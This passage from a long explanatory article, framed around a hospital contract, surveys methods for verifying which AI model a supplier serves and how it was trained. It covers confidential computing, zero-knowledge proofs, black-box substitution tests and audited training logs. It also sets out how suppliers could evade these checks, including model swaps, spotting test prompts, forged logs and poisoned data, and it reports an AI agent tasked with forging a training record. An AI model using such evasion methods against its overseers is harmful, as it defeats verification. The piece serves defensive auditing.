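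Someone trustworthy has to keep the reference value, because a supplier that maintains the list of approved measurements can approve the cheaper model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* recommends an independent custodian and a public log that would show any later change. The hospital can compute the fingerprint itself if the model's weights are public. With a secret model, a matching fingerprint shows only that the file is the one on the list, and the hospital can't tell whether that file was any good when it was listed.

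*Attestable Audits* closes part of this gap by connecting the fingerprint to a test result. When the supplier starts the service after an audit, a new environment downloads the signed audit record and includes it in its own attestation. It hashes the weights that the supplier loads and stops if they differ from the audited ones. Each reply then carries a signature that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the score. The scheme's designers suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court after an accident, to prove that the model at the wheel was the one that had passed its audit. (What the score tells anyone about safety is a separate matter.)

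Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It was slow and expensive:

| | Inside the enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The larger factor was the move from a GPU to an ordinary processor, which multiplied the cost by about 22. Isolation then roughly doubled it. The designers expect that the total overhead could fall to about five times with GPUs that support isolation.

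Memory limits also forced them to test a compressed copy of the model. In their procedure for this, the environment compresses the weights itself and signs the hashes of the original and the copy. The signature proves where the copy came from, but not that the two behave alike. On exam questions, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent, while a more precise version on the GPU, which could also take in longer text, scored 58.9 percent. If a contract lets the supplier audit one version and serve the other, it should at least state this explicitly.

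### Trust, size and availability

With attestation, the hospital has to trust the chip's maker instead of the supplier. In the prototype, that company was Amazon, which also owned the machines. The parties can run the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers and later rely on whichever manufacturer they trust. But then each manufacturer's environment holds the secret weights and test data, and a breach of any one of them can leak both.

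The supplier also has custody of the machine, so it could tamper with the hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May workshop organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, says that confidential computing (the industry's name for this use of isolated hardware) typically gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This may not matter much in an ordinary commercial dispute, since few suppliers would attack their own processors to reduce the cost of producing summaries. For a very large contract, the hospital might want tamper-evident enclosures or machines in a third party's building.

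Model size is a harder limit for now. According to the same report, current implementations are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

Few suppliers offer attested inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found none in the May 2026 documentation for the model APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, although Google and Amazon both rent out the underlying isolated machines. The paper did not cover Microsoft's Azure, which has described a service that runs a language model in an isolated virtual machine and lets customers check the approved model, software and prompt. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs outputs so that others can attribute them to a particular set of weights.

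Ansari thinks attested inference is two or three years away and blames product decisions for the delay, since the technology exists. That seems right for a model that fits on one GPU. For the largest models, the workshop report's point about memory suggests suppliers also have an engineering problem. They have their own reason to solve it, because the same signatures would reveal if an employee or intruder had tampered with a deployed model.

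### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital would not have to trust a chip maker. The supplier commits to its weights once, then sends a summary with a proof that the committed weights produced it from the note. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes such proofs as relying mainly on commitments, a protocol called sumcheck, and lookup tables.

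The commitments here fix a file, and the supplier can later "open" one at a position the checker chooses. To do so, the supplier reveals a value at that position and proves that it is consistent with the fingerprint, while keeping the rest secret.

Sumcheck is used to check multiplication by the weights, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. Each number a layer computes this way is a long sum of weights times inputs. The hospital could check these sums by redoing them, but it would need the weights and as much computing as the model itself uses. Sumcheck checks a sum of 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms in *n* short rounds of questions, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

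A sum of four terms is enough to see how it works. Suppose the supplier has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. We can number them with two binary digits and find a formula that produces them:

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 − *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*

so that *f*(0,0) = 3, *f*(0,1) = 5, *f*(1,0) = 2 and *f*(1,1) = 7.

1. The supplier adds up over *y* only and sends the result, *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*,0) + *f*(*x*,1) = 8 + *x*. The hospital checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 8 + 9 = 17.
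2. The hospital picks a random number, say 10, and works out that *g*(10) = 18. The supplier now has to show that *f*(10,0) + *f*(10,1) = 18. It sends *h*(*y*) = *f*(10,*y*) = −7 + 32*y*, and the hospital checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = −7 + 25 = 18.
3. The hospital picks another random number, say 4, and works out that *h*(4) = 121. The supplier opens its commitment to prove that *f*(10,4) really is 121.

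Now suppose the supplier claims that the total is 18. In the first step it needs a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 18, such as 8 + 2*x*. At the random point 10 this line gives 28, while the true line gives 18, so the supplier has to justify another false sum in the next step, and the final check against the commitment reveals the false claim. The supplier escapes only if one of the hospital's random numbers is exactly the point where a false line crosses the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, and real systems draw the random numbers from such a large range that they practically never hit that point.

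Between the multiplications, a network applies functions, such as the exponential, that are awkward to express as sums. For these, the supplier commits in advance to a table of valid input-output pairs and proves that every pair it used is in the table.

Many systems then chain the proofs together, from the last layer to the first. After checking the last layer's proof, the hospital is left with a claim about the previous layer's output, which it checks in the same way. It repeats this until the only claims left are about the note and the committed weights.

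### What the proofs cost

Proofs are quick to check but slow to make. AI chips are fast because they multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, whereas many proof systems work with numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the network. According to Xia and colleagues, a system called zkLLM needs 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. When they ran its public release themselves on a 7-billion-parameter model, each layer took 47.8 seconds to prove, 249 times as long as the layer's ordinary computation. At that rate, proving all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes.

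Other systems followed, including *zkGPT*, which was motivated by the concern that a provider may deploy a smaller model to cut costs and deceive its users. The table gives the proving times Xia and colleagues collected. Each system's developers measured their own times, on different machines and with different levels of precision and security, so only large differences mean much.

| System | Model | Proving time per token | Hardware |
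|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 s | One A100 GPU |
| *zkGPT* | GPT-2 | 0.68 s | CPU server |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.34 s | CPU server |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 0.69 s | CPU server |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.30 s | CPU server |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 s | One H100 GPU |

The last row stands out because, at 53 tokens per second, the company Attestable could prove 2,048 tokens in about 39 seconds for a model more than twice the size of zkLLM's. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the speed comes from an early benchmark on a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, with the model's multiplications converted to whole numbers. As of 12 August 2026, the company had not said which proof system it uses, so outside cryptographers could not check whether a cheat could forge a proof, which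 a court would need to know before relying on one.

Ansari found that none of the four vendors offers zero-knowledge proofs and estimates that the technology is five to ten years away, arguing that proving is orders of magnitude too slow for commercial use. Attestable's speed makes that estimate look pessimistic, at least for mid-sized models.

The hospital doesn't need a proof of every summary. Xia and colleagues discuss an arrangement in which the provider commits to its computations as it performs them and later proves only a random sample. Suppose the supplier uses a different model for 10 percent of the summaries. If the hospital demands proofs for 29 summaries chosen at random, the chance that at least one came from the wrong model is about 95 percent, since 0.9<sup>29</sup> is just under 0.05. Even at zkLLM's speed, and with 2,048 tokens for each note and its summary, 29 proofs take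 about six and a half hours on one GPU. The contract must treat failure to produce a proof as a breach. It must also require the supplier to run exactly the arithmetic it will later have to prove, or tiny rounding differences could make an honest supplier fail.

*NANOZK* instead proves each layer separately and, when proving all of them is impractical, uses a statistical measure to choose which ones to prove. Proving only some layers takes less computation, but it doesn't directly verify the layers left out.

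A valid proof can also establish less than the hospital thinks. Xia and colleagues modified zkLLM's public code to speed it up, and noticed that in this version a proof still passed after someone altered the weights, because the code did not tie their values to the claim. Such a proof cannot show which model ran. They also cite research showing that a provider can keep a model's architecture and parameter count but choose weights that make it work like a much smaller model. The proof is then correct, but the buyer gets a small model's work. As with attestation, the defence is to make sure the fingerprint in the contract belongs to weights that somebody has tested or that the hospital can inspect.

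The low-tech alternative is recomputation, in which an auditor with a copy of the weights reruns the model on a sample of the notes and compares the results. But the same model can give different outputs from the same input, partly because GPUs may add numbers in different orders and round differently. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with this problem. The supplier would have to let the auditor use its weights, and the hospital would have to trust the auditor with both the weights and the patients' notes.

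### Testing from the outside

All these methods need the supplier's cooperation. Without it, the hospital can only send prompts and study the replies.

Gao and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. The tester collects one set of replies from the API and another from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts. For any two replies to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which the text agrees. If both sets come from the same model, two replies from different sets should agree about as often as two from the same set. The test therefore calculates

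distance = (average agreement within the trusted set) + (average agreement within the API's set) − 2 × (average agreement between the sets).

To decide whether a distance is suspiciously large, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the replies into two random piles and count how often the distance between the piles is at least that large. If this happens in less than 5 percent of shuffles, the tester flags the API, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

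With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It rarely detected the mildest compression, from 32 bits per weight to 16. A harder version of the test, which compares the text character by character, detected every complete swap between models of different families. But it detected a swap between the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the sort of swap that would tempt a supplier most, only 75 percent of the time.

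In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, using a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. They flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights, and some of these differed as much as another model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar, making this by far the cheapest evidence available to the hospital.

A single flag would be weak evidence in court. Suppose again that one supplier in fifty swaps models. With a detection rate of 77.4 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the probability that a flagged supplier has swapped models is about 24 percent. If the hospital repeats the test with fresh replies and gets a second flag, the probability rises to about 83 percent. Each test costs a dollar, so repeating it seems well worth the money.

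The calculation assumes, however, that false alarms are random, so a second test would be unlikely to repeat one. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a false alarm that does repeat. If a provider runs the right model but adds its own standing prompt, the model produces different text, and the test wrongly flags the provider every time the hospital runs it. *AgentProv* proposes comparing which software tools the model calls in set situations instead of comparing its wording.

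*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to distinguish harmless changes from dishonest ones. Its test gave an average score of 0.04 when the provider slightly changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are, and 0.53 when the provider used a different model. It flagged the temperature change 8 percent of the time. The test was less reliable at telling apart endpoints that declared different levels of compression. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the results ranged from 0.67 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 1.00 for Qwen3-235B. Different companies ran the endpoints in each pair, so something other than compression may explain even these results.

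Tolerating honest settings makes substitution harder to detect, most clearly when the supplier swaps models for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that other tests, once adjusted to tolerate the same legitimate settings as its own, had no power to detect a 10 percent substitution from 200 requests. Its own method looks for individual replies that would be odd for the advertised model at any temperature. A substitute model leaves a few of these, whereas a changed setting shifts all the replies together. The method draws on replies from 26 honest endpoints serving two open models to establish how honest providers behave. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) goes further and estimates the share of requests that went to a substitute, which is useful for calculating a refund.

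A supplier that recognises the test prompts can also send those to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Zhu et al. (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore avoid query patterns that a supplier could detect, and compare the replies with those of an authentic copy that the tester runs. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that differences between models of one family can be subtle, and that a supplier can obscure them with prompts or by editing the output.

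Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, defined the substitution problem and compared ways of detecting it. The paper's later abstract calls methods that use software alone "fundamentally unreliable". Tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. Some APIs also report the probability that the model gave to each word. These probabilities should reveal much more than the text does, but they vary enough in normal operation to hide a substitution.

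That verdict is a little too strong for a buyer who mainly fears crude cheating, since a test that costs less than a dollar and catches every swap between model families is worth having. But a passed test proves little, and *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating one as a certificate of faithful service, because it covers only the prompts the tester sent.

The hospital also needs something to compare the replies with. For an open model, it can run the published weights. For a secret one, the only source of genuine replies may be the developer, so the tests are useful against resellers but much less useful against the developer. The hospital can still test whether the service has changed by collecting a few hundred replies in the week its doctors approve version X, leaving them with a neutral party, and comparing later replies with them. If it had done this before the March update,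 it would at least have evidence that something changed.

### Paying for results instead

A cheap, weak test can still help a buyer decide when to pay for a better one, as in the two-stage code inspection that Garbuz and colleagues describe. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) build similar contracts in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, under which the buyer pays for results and needs no proof of which model ran.

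Saig and colleagues tried this on existing data in which language models had answered 805 prompts. The provider could choose among GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. For the inspection, a person compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers assumed that an answer better than GPT-4 Turbo's was worth $2 to the buyer.

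Under the best contract, the buyer inspects only the short answers. The buyer pays $0.47 for a short answer that the human judge prefers and $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. Length matters because GPT-4o Mini, the cheapest of the three models, tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, so a short answer suggests that the provider used the better model. The provider does best under these terms by running GPT-4o. The buyer gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14 percent more than under the best contract that does not adapt to the first signal.

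In a second example, the provider chooses among six OpenAI models to fix software bugs, and the buyer runs two quick tests before deciding whether to run eight more. When tests are cheap, the best contract has the buyer run the extra tests after the code passes both quick ones. As tests get more expensive, the buyer runs the extra ones only after the code fails both, and eventually not at all. Saig and colleagues also prove that when the two rounds of tests are independent, the buyer can get the best model at the lowest cost with a contract that pays for at most one result of the first round and one of the second, which would be fairly easy to write into a clause.

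The length rule would probably fail in practice, because a real provider could tell GPT-4o Mini to keep its answers short. In the model, the provider chooses only which system to run, and the lengths follow from that choice. This is Holmström and Milgrom's problem again, since the buyer would be rewarding something that is easy to produce and isn't what it wants. Test results are harder to fake than length, so the software example is more convincing.

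Someone must also report the inspection honestly. A buyer that does its own grading saves $0.47 every time it calls a good answer bad, so the parties need a neutral grader. A court then verifies the grade. For summaries of patients' notes, a grader could compare each sampled summary with its note. But if the hospital's doctors approved version X after months of trials, the hospital can't tell from good grades on a sample whether the supplier is still running it.

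## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

The tools described so far can show, at best, that a particular file of weights produced the hospital's summaries. They don't show how the supplier made that file, which the contract may specify in detail. Suppose the supplier promised to fine-tune (further train) a named open model on 10,000 of the hospital's own notes. A fine-tuning service may skip some of the customer's data or use settings other than those it declared, as Xia and colleagues point out, and the customer sees only the finished model.

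### What the developer has to prove

Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples, calculates how the model's error on them would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

A proof of training has to show that this rule, applied to the declared starting weights and the declared data, produces the final weights.

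The order of the data also affects the final weights. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each step moves it a tenth of the way towards the current example. If the examples are 10 and then 20, the weight goes to 1 and then to 2.9. If 20 comes first, it goes to 2 and then to 2.8. A verifier who knows only the two examples can't tell which result is right, so the developer has to declare the order of the batches and any random numbers that affect training. In many training methods, each step also depends on running averages of past gradients, called the optimiser state.

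A developer that didn't keep this information during training usually can't reconstruct it later. If the model already exists, the hospital may only be able to get proof of training that hasn't happened yet, such as the fine-tuning on its own notes.

### Training logs and zero-knowledge proofs

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that the developer keep a log containing the weights saved at intervals during training and a list of the examples in each batch. A verifier reruns some of the intervals and checks that the results match the saved weights. One intended use was to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as training the model, but later work, notably *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), showed that cheats could forge such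 logs.

Even if the original argument had held, it would have given the hospital limited protection, because a supplier that trained on unlicensed notes might be willing to pay more for a forgery than a thief would.

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer commits to the data and the weights, then proves that it calculated each step correctly, so the proof doesn't rely on forgery taking a lot of computation. It uses the same building blocks as a proof of inference but has to cover much more. After running the model forwards, the computer works backwards through the layers to find the gradients, which in ordinary training takes about twice as many multiplications as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues put the prover's total memory use at about 2.9 terabytes. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte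 GPU only because the prover handles the layers one at a time. The prover has to repeat this process for every training step.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that produces a proof after each training step covering all the training so far. The proof is 1.36 megabytes and can be checked in about a tenth of a second, however long the training runs. But Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each step for an image network with only 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images. At that speed, proving a single pass through 50,000 images would take about 48 days. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a different network of the same size, so proving time depends heavily on the design of the network and of the proof.

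For large language models, researchers have started with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single LoRA steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using a system they later renamed VeriLoRA. Proving a step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Committing to the intermediate values took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. A newer system, VFT, which Xia and colleagues include in their review, proves a step in 17 to 31 seconds and combines the proofs into one certificate for the whole run.

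The table shows how long each system would take to prove 10,000 steps. The systems ran on different hardware with different batch sizes, so the comparison is rough. The VeriLoRA times include the commitments.

| System | What it proves | Time per step | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Training a 10-million-parameter image network | 22 minutes | 153 days |
| *zkDL* | Training an 8-layer, 10-million-parameter network | Under 1 second | Under 3 hours |
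| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter language model | 278 seconds | 32 days |
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter language model | 803 seconds | 93 days |
| VFT | Fine-tuning a language model of unreported size | 17–31 seconds | 2–4 days |

If each training step handles one note, the supplier could prove the hospital's fine-tuning at VFT's speed in less than a week on a few GPUs. That seems tolerable for a contract of any size. These systems are far from able to prove the original training of a leading model, because it takes vastly more computation per step and changes all the weights.

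### Replaying a random sample of steps

Rerunning a step takes much less time than proving it. On a small image network like the one Kaizen was tried on, the method in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) needed about 6 seconds per step for training and auditing, about 220 times less than Kaizen. However, the auditor has to see the data and the weights, and rerunning every step takes about as much computation as the training did. The obvious way to reduce this computation is to rerun only a random sample of steps.

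Suppose the auditor checks each step with probability *p*, and the developer falsified *k* steps. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them escape with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If the auditor checks 1 percent of steps, a single false step goes undetected 99 percent of the time. A developer with 100 false steps goes undetected about 37 percent of the time, and one with 500 about 0.7 percent of the time.

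A penalty can partly make up for this. Suppose cheating saves the supplier $1 million and the audit never flags an honest supplier. A penalty of about $1.6 million is enough to deter cheating that involves 100 false steps, but the penalty has to be $100 million if only one step is false.

The supplier therefore has a reason to concentrate its cheating in a few steps. With batches of 500 notes, it could fit 500 unlicensed notes into one false step. One step changes the weights only slightly, so the supplier's gain is limited, but before accepting a 1 percent sample, the hospital should ask how many steps a harmful change would need.

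The formula also assumes that the supplier commits to its results before it learns which steps the auditor will check, and that it can't discard a failed run. With 100 false steps, a supplier that could keep trying would need fewer than three runs, on average, to get one that passed. A contract can deal with this by requiring the supplier to register every run in advance and counting any abandoned run as a failure.

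If someone reruns the whole training and gets different final weights, an arbitrator can find the disputed step quickly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes the method, which blockchain systems already use for simpler computations. Both sides commit to their records, and the arbitrator compares them at the halfway point. If the records match there, the dispute is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this about 20 times narrows a million steps down to one, which the arbitrator can rerun, so a court would only have to rule on one small calculation.

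### Why every bit has to match

Replay works best if an honest training step gives exactly the same result twice, but rounding on GPUs can change the result, as it can when an auditor reruns a finished model. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum into many parts and may combine them in a different order each time.

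These differences rarely matter in ordinary use, but even the smallest one changes the fingerprint of the weights, so an honest developer would fail the check. The next step would also start from slightly different weights, and the differences could grow.

An auditor could accept results that are close but not identical. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes TAO, a system that measures how much the result of each operation varies across hardware when the computation is run honestly, and accepts results within those limits. This is riskier for training than for a single answer, because a dishonest developer can use the allowance at every step. If the limit lets a weight drift by one part in 100,000 per step, over 100,000 steps the drift could add up to as much as the weight itself.

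The stricter solution is to make the GPU add in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) measured the slowdown when eight GPUs train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The fixed order slowed training by 1.6 percent with passages of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 percent with passages of 8,192. The slowdown can be much greater when several GPUs share the work of a single layer. For large exchanges between GPUs in the same machine, the settings that gave repeatable results cut communication speed by 64 to 89 percent.

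Another method in the survey has the developer calculate with extra precision, round after intermediate steps and record selected rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. Whichever method the parties choose, they should write it into the contract, along with the hardware and software versions. Otherwise the developer could fail an audit because the auditor used a newer GPU.

### Training Witnesses

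*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) presents the most complete working system for checking language-model training by replay. Liu and Sharma wanted to make machine-learning research more reproducible by letting researchers prove what data they had trained on without asking anyone to repeat an expensive run, but the same evidence would also suit a buyer.

Their software runs alongside the training and does the following at each step:

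1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser state and the batch of data.
2. The training program carries out the step, and the software records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
3. The software derives a random number from the record so far, which decides whether it will check this step. If so, it repeats the step using the declared update program and compares the results.
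4. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and discards the signing key.

Because the random number depends on the fingerprints of the results, the trainer must commit to a result before finding out whether the software will check it. The hashes chain the records together, so nobody can later remove or rewrite a step without breaking the chain. A verifier checks the signatures, confirms that each step starts where the last one ended, and looks for the fingerprint of the final weights in the record. In the tests, one processor core could run these checks.

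The software also measures the size of the update program. Without a size limit, a trainer could hide undeclared data inside the program.

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the software first reduces them to a smaller set of weighted sums. Suppose a row of the model contains three weights, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the software records 2*a* + 3*b* + 6*c*. Altering one weight changes the sum, so a trainer who wants to hide a change has to alter at least two, for example by raising *a* by 3 and lowering *b* by 2. With *l* randomly chosen sums for each row, a hidden change has to alter at least *l* + 1 weights in that row.

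Liu and Sharma prove limits on how often cheating can go undetected, but the protection these limits give depends on the kind of cheating. A supplier that trains on different notes will usually change the optimiser state as well as the weights. The software compares the full optimiser state whenever it checks a step, so the simple formula (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> applies.

The guarantee is much weaker if the supplier edits a few weights directly and leaves the optimiser state as declared. Suppose the software records 20 sums per row, and the supplier changes 21 weights in one row of a 2-billion-parameter model so that all 20 sums stay the same. When the software checks the step, it also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly, but the chance of picking an altered weight is about one in 100 million.

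Liu and Sharma attacked their own fingerprint to test whether such a tiny edit could do anything useful. They tried to change how a 100-million-parameter model behaved on chosen passages while preserving its normal behaviour and its fingerprint. The fingerprint exposed all the altered models they report. In another test, some artificial changes to the weights went undetected, but these had almost no effect on the model's output. The results are encouraging, though a larger model may give an attacker more room to change its behaviour undetected.

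Liu and Sharma also tested the system against false data, checking 1 percent of training steps. It caught substituted, added and omitted text almost every time when the amount was large enough, according to earlier research, to poison a model. A statistical method that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023 did not reliably catch additions, because it looks for signs that the model has memorised the declared data, and a model can show those signs even if it has also trained on something else. Liu and Sharma spread the false text evenly through training, so these results don't show how well the system would catch a supplier that put it all into a few steps.

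The tests covered models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At 2 billion parameters, on two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. At that rate, a run that would otherwise cost $1 million in GPU time would cost up to $190,000 more. The method costs far less than any zero-knowledge proof of training, and it checks the arithmetic the GPU used.

The system requires trust in software that runs on the supplier's own computer. The core of that software is an obfuscated program, which Liu and Sharma scrambled to make it hard to read or alter. If the supplier can extract the program's keys or change what it does, the signatures are worthless. The system has not had a full professional security audit. Liu and Sharma gave a copy of the software to an AI agent running on the model Kimi K3 and asked it to forge a record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours.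 A supplier with millions of dollars at stake could try for months. Their mathematical proofs assume that a stronger method, such as a zero-knowledge proof, protects this part of the system, but the fast version they tested uses the obfuscated program instead.

The record also begins with the declared starting weights. If those weights were already trained on unlicensed notes, an accurate record of the fine-tuning won't show it. The hospital can reduce this risk by requiring a public starting model, whose fingerprint it can check, but then it has to trust whoever trained that model.

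### A design for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to verify the training of models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They have regulation and international agreements in mind, where the parties may not trust software on each other's machines or chips from a single manufacturer. Their design has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
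2. During training, the GPUs fingerprint six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes these fingerprints in a chain.
3. Meanwhile, a device outside the developer's control fingerprints the data that passes between the machines.
4. The auditor chooses steps and values at random. The developer reruns those calculations and gives a zero-knowledge proof that they agree with the published fingerprints and, where relevant, with the network record.

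The network device is there because the developer produces all the other fingerprints. Without it, a developer could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place.

The proofs rely on sampling. To check a large multiplication, the auditor picks 4,605 entries in the result, and the proof covers only those. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the probability that the sample includes none of them is about 10<sup>−20</sup>. The proof also follows the GPU's own rounding rules. Earlier systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU normally performs.

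Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that is the cost of making the GPUs' results repeatable. The fingerprints would add 0.5 to 1.5 percent, and a typical set of audits would cost about $326,000.

They contrast this with a 2025 estimate by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 500,000 times. The gap is large mainly because the new design proves only a small part of the training. Proving one full step, even with sampling inside it, would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run this way would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times as much as the training. The proposed budget pays for proofs of ten full steps and about 10,600 smaller checks.

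Sampling on this scale should catch large lies easily. If a developer secretly used twice as much data as it declared, about half the steps would contain undeclared data, and seven random checks of the input would find one with 99 percent probability. To find at least one of 500 false inputs among 100,000 steps with the same probability, the auditor would need about 920 checks. These would cost only about $11,000 at the estimated maximum of $12 for the simplest kind of check. However, checking the input alone doesn't prove that the developer calculated the rest of the step correctly.

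Hardware errors can make an honest developer look guilty. Computer chips occasionally corrupt a number without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a training run of this size. If each one spoiled a different step, ten randomly chosen full-step checks would have about a 1 to 10 percent chance of hitting at least one. A dishonest developer could also blame a failed check on a faulty chip, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to tell chip errors from cheating. A contract could allow a small number of unexplained failures, or require further checks before any penalty applies.

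The design is still a plan. Its authors measured the overhead of repeatable arithmetic on a 7-billion-parameter model and estimated most of the other overhead. They think a deployable prototype is about 36 months away if researchers make progress on thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward calculation for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic, which nobody has done yet. If that can't be done with reasonable overhead, they will have to redesign the system.

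The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leaves out much of how developers now build leading models. For now, it covers only the first stage of training, and only for models that use all their weights on every input. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network decides which parts of the model process each piece of text, so the developer can't fully specify the calculation in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples and receives scores for them, so a proof would have to cover how the model produced each example and how the developer scored it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline extensions for both.

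### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof of training would cover only what the supplier declared, and the supplier has some freedom in what to declare. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a developer who picks the random seed can bias the model while carrying out every step correctly. For example, the supplier could train the model with fifty seeds, keep the result that suits it best and give a valid proof of that run.

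The hospital could prevent this by supplying the seed itself, after the supplier has committed to the data and the procedure. Tan and colleagues ignore the training steps and instead prove that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one for the data. But their method requires a convex problem, in which every downhill path leads to the lowest possible error, and training a large neural network is not a convex problem.

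The seed leaves a fairly small gap compared with the data. A proof can show that the supplier used the 10,000 notes it committed to without showing that it had the right to use them, or that it hadn't used others in an earlier run. If someone added poisoned examples to the notes before the supplier committed to them, a flawless proof would still confirm that the model had trained on those notes, including the poisoned examples.

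The proof also cannot show that the training procedure was a good one. The supplier could prove every step of the fine-tuning the hospital paid for, and the model could still leave out a patient's drug allergy. Some systems, such as zkLLMPoT, prove how well a model performs on inputs the auditor chooses, but that is evidence of how the model behaves on those inputs, not of how it was trained.

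## Can anyone prove what data a model was trained on?

A valid proof of training shows that the supplier used the notes it declared, but the hospital usually wants to know something else. In its contract, the supplier promises that it used only licensed data. A careful lawyer would add promises that the supplier fine-tuned the model on the hospital's 10,000 notes, left out the notes of patients who refused consent, and will never train other models on the notes the hospital sends for summarising. These four promises need different evidence.

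| Promise | Evidence that the supplier kept it | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| We used this data | A trace of the data in the model, or a record of the training | A full record without the data |
| We did not use this data | A complete record of everything that went into the model | A trace of the data in the model |
| We had a licence for all the data | A complete record, plus proof of rights to every item | One item used without rights |
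| We will not train on your data | A complete record of every model the supplier trains | A trace of the data in any of them |

Finding traces of the hospital's notes in the fine-tuned model would help the supplier show that it did the work, while finding them in another model would help the hospital show a breach.

### Looking for traces in the finished model

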